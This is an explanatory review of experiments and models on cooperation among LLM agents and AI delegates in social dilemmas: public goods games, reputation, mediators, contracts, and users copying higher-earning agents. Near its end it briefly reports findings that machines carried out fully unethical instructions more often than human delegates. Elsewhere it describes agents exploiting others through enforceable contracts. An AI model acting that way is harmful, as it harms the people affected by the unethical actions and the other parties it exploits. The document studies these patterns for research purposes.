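*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own points. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen3 model and the older GPT-4o. Every combination of these models played four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game in which each player has 1 point to keep or contribute. The MPCR is 0.5, so each player earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

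When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. These included Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, so the failure to cooperate is not limited to reasoning models. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but only about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game.

The instructions probably explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, which in a single public goods game means contributing nothing. Li and Shirado used the same MPCR but set no goal, and GPT-4o nearly always contributed. The results therefore show that a user who asks such a model only for the best personal result should expect a self-serving agent, but not that recent models are selfish by default.

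The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under each mechanism. On this scale, 0 percent is what they earn if everybody defects and 100 percent is what they earn if everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Mechanism | Public goods game | All four games | All four games, after selection |
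|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 10% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, shorter record | 17% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 88% | 80% | 100% |

### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, the same agents keep playing together and can see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another. If the other two players contribute until somebody defects and then stop for good, a defector in the public goods game gains 0.5 points immediately but loses 0.5 in every later round. There are four later rounds on average, so the defector loses an average of 2 points over those rounds.

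Cooperation was therefore worthwhile for an agent that expected the others to play this way. Yet the models achieved only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game, compared with 77 percent in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In a group of three, an agent that stops contributing in response to a defector also hurts the other contributor, who may then stop too. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often kept their point in the first round, before they had seen another agent defect.

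In the reputation setup, agents meet new partners every round and see a record of those partners' past actions. The shorter version of the record covers the partner's own recent games, and the longer version adds information about the agents the partner played with and their earlier partners. In theory the extra information helps because, without it, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector looks like a defector itself.

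In practice the models cooperated less when they had the longer record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. In both versions, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation did little to help an agent.

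Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had more success with RepuNet, a system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After two agents interact, each writes a short assessment of the other, with a score between −1 and 1. An agent that is especially pleased or displeased can gossip about its partner, and agents that hear the gossip revise their own assessments. Each agent then decides whether to stay connected to the other for future interactions.

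Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about volunteering for a shared resource, and an investment game. Without RepuNet, agents exploited one another and cooperation broke down in all three games. With it, cooperation lasted, and agents with good reputations formed tight clusters that excluded defectors. When the researchers removed individual parts of the system, cooperation fell and sometimes collapsed.

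The ability to cut ties may explain why reputation worked better in RepuNet than in *CoopEval*, where agents could not choose their partners. An agent that can avoid a defector does not have to cooperate less with others, so its response does not lead them to withdraw cooperation too. RepuNet's agents also used brief written assessments instead of long histories. However, they preferred to share good news about others, which could give defectors more time to exploit new partners.

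RepuNet uses peer sanctions, because the agents themselves decide whom to exclude. This requires them to recognise one another, which anonymous users of a shared online service cannot do.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a program that makes choices for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everybody can read beforehand. In the three-player public goods game, a good plan is to contribute everyone's points if all three agents delegate, and otherwise to keep the points of those that did. If the other two delegate, an agent earns 1.5 points by joining them and at most 1 point by refusing. If somebody else refuses, an agent loses nothing by delegating. The mediator in effect turns the agents into conditional cooperators that withhold their contributions before a free rider can profit from them.

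This plan is fragile because a single refusal ends all cooperation. But a mediator that still contributed when only two agents delegated would give the third agent 2 points for refusing. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and about 70 percent of random groups of three drawn from the six models include at least one of them. That probably explains much of why mediation achieved less than half of the possible gain in the public goods game.

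A contract instead changes the payoff of each action. For example, three agents might agree that anyone who keeps their point owes each of the other two 0.3 points. An agent that keeps its point then gains 0.5 points but owes 0.6, so each agent does better by contributing, regardless of what the others do. If everyone contributes, no points are transferred.

Once such a contract is in force, defection by some agents gives the others no reason to stop cooperating, because no agent's best choice depends on how many others cooperate. This is the main reason to expect contracts to work better than reputation or repetition in a population with some self-serving agents.

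Tewolde and colleagues let the agents propose contracts and mediators and vote on them. The game then carried out the winning plan perfectly, without deducting anything from the agents' payoffs for enforcement. The researchers did not test punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff.

Agents can also agree to bad contracts. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's result varied widely from run to run, but it shows that an enforceable agreement can be used to exploit an agent that signs it.

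Agreement may also be much harder to reach in a large population. A contract takes effect only if every player accepts it. If each agent independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting, 86 percent of groups of three would have a contract, but fewer than 1 percent of groups of 100 would. A small minority could then block the rule by refusing to sign. A platform that can impose the rule does not need their consent. The operator of an online service can usually see how many requests each AI assistant sends, even if its users cannot, and could limit those requests or charge for them.

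In the simulation of selection, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared when no mechanism supported cooperation, and the small initial gain from cooperation nearly vanished. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated effectively earned more and spread, until almost all agents cooperated.

### Rules that agents vote on but enforce themselves

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also let agents vote on a rule, but did not enforce it for them. Their agents fish from a shared lake. If R fish remain after the day's catch, the next stock is

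R + r × R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. With K = 100 and r = 0.6, a stock of 50 grows by 15 fish, but a stock of 10 grows by only 5.4. At r = 0.2, which the researchers use for a harsh environment, the increases are 5 and 1.8. Heavy fishing therefore also reduces future catches.

The agents are not told this formula. In each round they choose how hard to fish, can pay to punish another agent, and learn how well some of the others are doing. Each agent also proposes a rule in ordinary language, such as a limit on fishing, and the group votes on the proposals. Every agent receives the winning rule, but each decides for itself whether to follow it and whom to punish for breaking it.

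A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed. In the richer environment, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted nearly 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted around 30. Most groups in the harsh environment collapsed much earlier. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because agents that fish too little can starve even when fish are plentiful.

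To find out what helped, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model.

| What agents had | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The figure for groups with both is an estimate from the overall average of 21.0, assuming each version had the same number of runs.

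Voting helped most when agents could not see who was doing well. Groups that started with selfish attitudes and had only the vote lasted 38 rounds on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate those who succeed in the short term. Heavy fishing brings quick success in this game, so copying high earners can undermine a rule that the group has just adopted. The vote did not help every model equally. GPT-4o groups with only the vote lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models.

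All four versions allowed punishment, so the comparison does not show whether punishing one another helped the language models.

### Taking the mechanism away

When punishment ended in Zurich, people's contributions dropped at once. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in a fishing simulation where they switched punishment off after 15 rounds. Cooperation quickly declined and the fish stock ran down faster. But the agents were simple programs, not language models. They followed numerical rules and tended to copy whoever earned more, so heavy fishing was likely to spread once it no longer brought fines.

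The closest evidence on whether sanctions make cooperation a habit in language models comes from agents that chose to leave a group with sanctions. One o1-preview agent gave all its tokens in that group, gave nothing after moving to the group without sanctions, and gave everything again when it returned. Its cooperation depended on which group it was in. This is only one agent, and it may have moved because it had already decided to stop contributing.

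The models in *CoopEval* started each game afresh, whether or not it included a mechanism, so they could not form a habit of cooperating. They mostly explained their cooperation in terms of their own gain and what the other players would rationally do. An agent that cooperates for these reasons would likely stop once the rule that made cooperation profitable is removed, unless it has a new reason to continue.

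## Models of users who choose and copy AI agents

In the experiments described so far, agents changed their behaviour in response to other agents. Users can also change an agent, by rewriting its instructions or switching to another model. An agent in a public goods game reacts to how much the others contribute, while a user choosing an agent looks at how much each one earns. So even if cooperation lasts through each game a mixed group plays, it can disappear over many games as users gradually replace the agents that sustain it with ones that earn more.

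### Strategies written before play

Willis and colleagues simulated both kinds of change. They asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to design strategies for a public goods game and two other social dilemmas. Half of the requests asked for a collective strategy (or a synonym such as "altruistic" or "prosocial"), and half asked for a selfish one (or a synonym such as "opportunistic"). The model described its strategy in words, then turned the description into a short program. Each model wrote 512 programs per instruction for each game.

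A program can respond to earlier rounds, but nobody revises it during play. This made it easy to run games with hundreds of agents. It also resembles how a user sets a policy for an AI assistant and then leaves it alone.

In the public goods game, each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute, and play lasts 20 rounds. Players learn only how many of the others contributed in the previous round. Groups have 4, 16, 64 or 256 members. The multiplier is 2 at every group size, so the MPCR falls from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.03 in groups of 64 and less than 0.01 in groups of 256. At this multiplier, Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that a single selfish player is enough to prevent cooperation in a game played once, so under that theory any cooperation in mixed groups would have to come from repeated play.

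To compare the programs, the researchers ran each one against every possible sequence of choices by three opponents over seven rounds. The collective programs written by Claude contributed 68 percent of the time, those by GPT 67 percent and those by Gemini 39 percent. The selfish programs contributed 8, 9 and 14 percent of the time, respectively. On average, the collective programs by Claude and GPT came closest to contributing if at least one of the three opponents had contributed in the previous round, while Gemini's came closest to contributing only if all three had. Both rules are forms of conditional cooperation, although the instructions asked only for a group-minded strategy.

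The researchers then mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in every proportion. For Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to around 40 percent. Above that level, their groups did reasonably well even with many selfish members. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, mainly because its selfish programs often contributed in the first round.

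The published code helps explain how groups can tolerate so many selfish agents. For each model and instruction, Willis and colleagues print the program closest to the average. GPT's collective program contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. Its selfish program keeps its point in the first two rounds and the last one. In between, it generally contributes if at least half of the others did so in each of the previous two rounds and the number contributing is not falling. Once cooperation is established, the selfish program cooperates for most of the game, so it is not strictly a free rider.

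Suppose a group of 64 contains 32 copies of the collective program and 32 of the selfish one. Exactly half the group contributes in the first two rounds, the selfish programs join in the third, and everybody contributes until the last round. The group achieves 92.5 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. If a single user switches from the collective program to the selfish one, only 31 agents contribute in the first round, nobody contributes after that, and the group achieves 2.4 percent of the possible gain. The actual mixtures contain hundreds of different programs with different requirements, so their welfare falls less abruptly and at a somewhat different point.

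### How a stable mixture erodes

The same two programs show why tolerance within a game does not protect cooperation between games. The table gives each agent's total earnings over 20 rounds in a group of 64.

| Collective agents | Selfish agents | Each collective agent earns | Each selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
| 32 | 32 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| 31 | 33 | 20.0 | 21.0 |

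In the first two rows, cooperation is stable, and the selfish members don't cause any agent to withdraw. But the selfish agents earn 3 points more because they keep their point in three rounds. A user who compares the two programs will prefer the selfish one. With 50 collective agents, a user who switches to it gains 2.9 points, and each of the others loses about 0.1.

The gain from switching stays about the same until 32 collective agents are left. The next user to switch hopes to go from 37 points to 40 but ends up with 21, and everybody else loses at least as much. Users who copy their peers can't foresee this from earnings, because they compare two agents at the same moment and don't see how much more everyone would have earned if fewer people had switched. After this drop, the selfish agents still earn more, as the last row shows, so copying the better earner cannot bring cooperation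 back.

Copying is less harmful in small groups because each agent has more effect on the outcome. In a group of four with these programs, two collective agents are enough for cooperation. If exactly one of the other three members is collective, a user earns 37 points by running the collective program and 20.5 by running the selfish one. When groups form at random, the collective program earns more on average if about 1 to 82 percent of users run it. In groups of 64, a single agent rarely changes the outcome, so the selfish program spreads until about half the users run it and groups begin to fail.

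### Copying over many generations

The full simulation has 512 users, whose agents play at least four games in random groups in each generation. Each user then compares earnings with one other user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The copier receives a new program of the same kind, on the assumption that people can tell one another which model they use and what they asked for, but usually do not know the exact strategy.

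A user has a 50 percent chance of copying another who earned the same. The chance rises to at most 73 percent if the other user earned more, and falls no lower than 27 percent if the other earned less. This pressure is weak, but it accumulates. A lead of 3 points in a group of 64 raises the chance of copying to about 51 percent, which would take a selfish program from 1 percent of users to half of them in just under 200 of the simulation's 2,000 generations.

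The next table shows results averaged over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 percent, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100 percent, the highest. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, players take a smaller or larger amount from a stock that grows back.

| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare |
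|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, cooperation nearly vanished in the public goods game. The result was no better in the collective-risk game, where these groups scored 23 percent and a group in which nobody ever contributed would score 24 percent. The lowest score in that game goes to a group that falls one contributor short of the target, because all its contributions are wasted.

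The 11 percent of users who still had collective instructions in the public goods game were probably not committed cooperators. Their programs mostly stopped contributing once others stopped, so they lost little by comparison and their instructions were slow to disappear. The simulation also keeps reintroducing collective instructions by changing a few users' settings at random in every generation.

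Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some small groups contain only collective agents, and these groups do so well that others copy their members. But the fixed multiplier also matters, because an agent that contributes 1 point loses a net 0.5 points in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. The simulation therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of a weaker incentive. Keeping the MPCR at 0.5 in a group of 64 would require a multiplier of 32. The fixed multiplier is probably more realistic for a shared online service.

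Users in the simulation could also switch between models, which limits what one developer can achieve. Gemini's programs sustained cooperation best when they played only with each other. But in the public goods game with groups of 64, only 18 percent of users ended up with Gemini, while 65 percent ran GPT with selfish instructions. A model that does well in tests with copies of itself can still lose users to a less cooperative model that earns more in mixed groups.

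Having each agent play four times as many games per generation made almost no difference, but changing how strongly users respond to earnings did. When users responded four times as strongly, the collective share in the public goods game fell to 18 percent in groups of 4 and 4 percent in groups of 64. When they responded a quarter as strongly, the shares were 53 and 23 percent. The collective share was lower in larger groups in every case.

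The simulated users care only about earnings, can see what others earn, and switch at no cost. Willis and colleagues note that they left out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, both of which would slow the process. They say the results show where copying tends to lead but don't predict how long it would take. The agents also have no reputations or contracts. In simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, these changed which models earned most.

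### An AI that cannot defect

Agents in the simulation cannot see what program anyone else is running, so a user gains no trust by choosing a cooperative one. Ao and Wu study the opposite case, in which people meet in pairs and each can see which AI the other has chosen. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma with four possible payoffs:

- T for defecting against someone who cooperates
- R for each player if both cooperate
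- P for each player if both defect
- S for cooperating with someone who defects

T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. As in the first section, b is the extra satisfaction that conditional cooperators get from mutual cooperation, and nobody can see another person's type. In the model, R + b is greater than T.

If a conditional cooperator thinks the other person will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth q(R + b) + (1 − q)S and defecting is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is at least as good when q is no smaller than

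κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

This is the general form of the cutoff in the first section. Ao and Wu illustrate it with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, which gives κ = 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1) = 1/2. Conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40 percent, everyone defects and earns 1.

Suppose each person can choose between two AI delegates. One can only cooperate, and the other can cooperate or defect as its user wishes. Ao and Wu call the first a "moral AI", meaning only that it cannot defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI will cooperate too, because they can see that it is unable to defect and so don't need to trust the intentions of the stranger using it.

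Its user gains cooperation from conditional cooperators who would otherwise have defected, but earns S whenever the other person is selfish. The gain outweighs the loss for at least some users if conditional cooperators make up more than (P − S)/(R + b − S) of the population. Cooperation becomes possible above this share, which is one sixth in the example, compared with one half without AI.

Some conditional cooperators still prefer the unconstrained AI, because it lets them cooperate with constrained agents and protect themselves against everyone else. As more people adopt the constrained AI, the unconstrained AI becomes more attractive to them, until the two choices are equally good. The table uses Ao and Wu's formulas to show the result for several populations below κ. The earnings in the table leave out the extra satisfaction b.

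| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 percent, both types earn more than the 1 point they would earn without AI. Selfish people gain more because they choose the unconstrained AI and use it to defect against agents that cannot defect in return.

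Ao and Wu then assume that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more, so each row of the table leads to the one below it. Conditional cooperators become rarer and fewer people want the constrained AI. The process stops when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population and nobody uses the constrained AI. The constrained AI supports cooperation for a time but leaves fewer people willing to cooperate. Without AI, everybody in the original population would have earned the same, so the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent.

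Hendrycks expects restrained AI to lose because restraint leaves it with fewer profitable options. In this model, people choose the constrained AI because of its restraint, and demand for it falls only because the people who benefit from its promise become rarer. This process is also probably slower than the one in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. A user can copy an instruction in a minute, but what people want from an interaction changes less easily, and it may not follow earnings as closely as it does in the model.

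### Hidden choices, loopholes and refusal

Ao and Wu test how far the result depends on their assumptions. First, they let people see the other side's AI only some of the time. The constrained AI becomes less useful because a commitment can't persuade people to cooperate if they don't see it. If people see it half the time, the share of conditional cooperators at which nobody wants the constrained AI doubles from one sixth to one third, and selection then stops at one third as well. Hiding the choice of AI therefore makes cooperation harder to achieve but leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. In the example, the formula holds only if people see the other side's AI more than a third of the time, which would not be true of an anonymous online service.

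Loopholes have the opposite effect. Suppose the constraint fails in 20 percent of encounters, leaving the user free to defect. Other conditional cooperators still benefit from cooperating with such an agent, because it usually cooperates. Its user can also sometimes defect, which makes the agent more attractive. People therefore keep using it until conditional cooperators make up only one seventh of the population. A slightly unreliable constraint thus lasts longer than a perfect one, and selection reduces the share of conditional cooperators further.

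The problem can disappear if people can see a partner's AI before deciding whether to interact. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, since otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns R, or 3 points in the example, so neither type has an advantage over the other.

However, other equilibria still favour selfish people. If a refusal gives each side 0.5 points in the example, conditional cooperators can keep declining even when they make up only 8 percent of the population, a share at which the basic model predicts no further decline. The right to refuse therefore helps only if people coordinate on using it to exclude unconstrained agents. It would also be hard to use in a public goods game, where an agent usually cannot avoid one member without leaving the whole group.

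### What people choose when they delegate

Neither model tests what people do when they can hand their decisions to an agent. Several experiments have tested this with the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a target together or probably lose everything it has left. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions reach 120, they keep what remains. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it.

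Some participants chose one of five simple agents to play for them, without knowing how anyone else had chosen. Others set an agent's responses themselves. Neither group could intervene once the game started.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents chosen from five | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that participants configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

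Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent commits its user to a plan, which prevents the user from withdrawing in anger or fear when others give too little. But the evidence for higher success is modest. If delegation had no effect, the delegating groups would still outperform the groups of people by at least this much about one time in six.

More importantly, the game gives selfish players a reason to contribute. If everyone gives 2 units per round, each player keeps 20. If one player gives nothing and the others do not make up for it, the group misses the target, and that player keeps 4 units on average. In the public goods game, a player always earns more by withholding a contribution. People who chose contributing agents in this experiment might therefore have chosen differently in a public goods game.

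The agents that participants configured are better evidence of how delegates would respond to defectors. About 41 percent were compensators, which give more when others give less. Only about 10 percent were reciprocators, which give more when others give more, and 8 percent never gave. Cooperation among compensators would not unravel as the first section describes, because when some agents gave less, others would give more. But the agents that gave less would benefit. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that earnings varied more when participants delegated, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

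A later experiment made free riding less costly. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss if the group missed it. If the other three players give their fair share, a player who gives nothing keeps 20 units on average, the same as one who gives a fair share.

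When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups that delegated to agents contributed more than groups that played for themselves. When they could also give 1 or 3, contributions did not differ significantly. Delegation did not make groups more successful in either case. With all five options, 91 percent of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with roughly half of the delegating groups. People could adjust their contributions as the target came closer, but an agent with slightly wrong settings could not correct those settings during the game.

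The participants then played an unexpected second game with the same partners and could reprogram their agents beforehand. This is the closest experimental evidence on how users revise an agent after it meets uncooperative partners. Participants whose groups had failed in the first game increased their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among the groups without delegation, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, although only seven of these groups had failed.

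Encouragingly, failure led users to make their agents more generous. But participants revised their agents only once and knew only how their own group had done. They could not find and copy the highest-earning agents across many groups, and such copying drives the decline in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. The experiments are better evidence of how generous a population of delegates might be at first than of whether it would stay generous.

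One model combines delegation with copying and reaches a more hopeful result. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) compared people who make mistakes while playing the game with people who make mistakes when choosing an agent to play for them. In both cases, people tend to copy strategies that earn more. Populations that chose ready-made agents reached the target more often than those that played for themselves at error rates up to about 45 percent, or about 16 percent if people programmed their own agents. When delegation was optional, copying favoured delegation in the long run.

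The model used groups of six with a 90 percent risk of loss, where one player's contribution often decides whether everyone loses. This setting is much closer to the groups of four in Willis and colleagues' simulation than to its groups of 64, where copying nearly ended cooperation even in a collective-risk game.

The benefits of delegation also depend on what people ask for. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review the experiments on delegation and find mixed evidence. People have bargained more fairly through programmed agents, but they have cooperated less with machines than with other people and have exploited cooperative machines. Han and colleagues warn that this exploitation could become common if rules required every AI system to cooperate. Ao and Wu find the same weakness in an AI that cannot defect.

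Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people requested more dishonest behaviour when they could set a general goal for a machine than when they had to specify each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did. Most users of AI assistants give them general goals, so the agents they deploy may act more selfishly than the agents that participants chose or programmed step by step in the collective-risk experiments.
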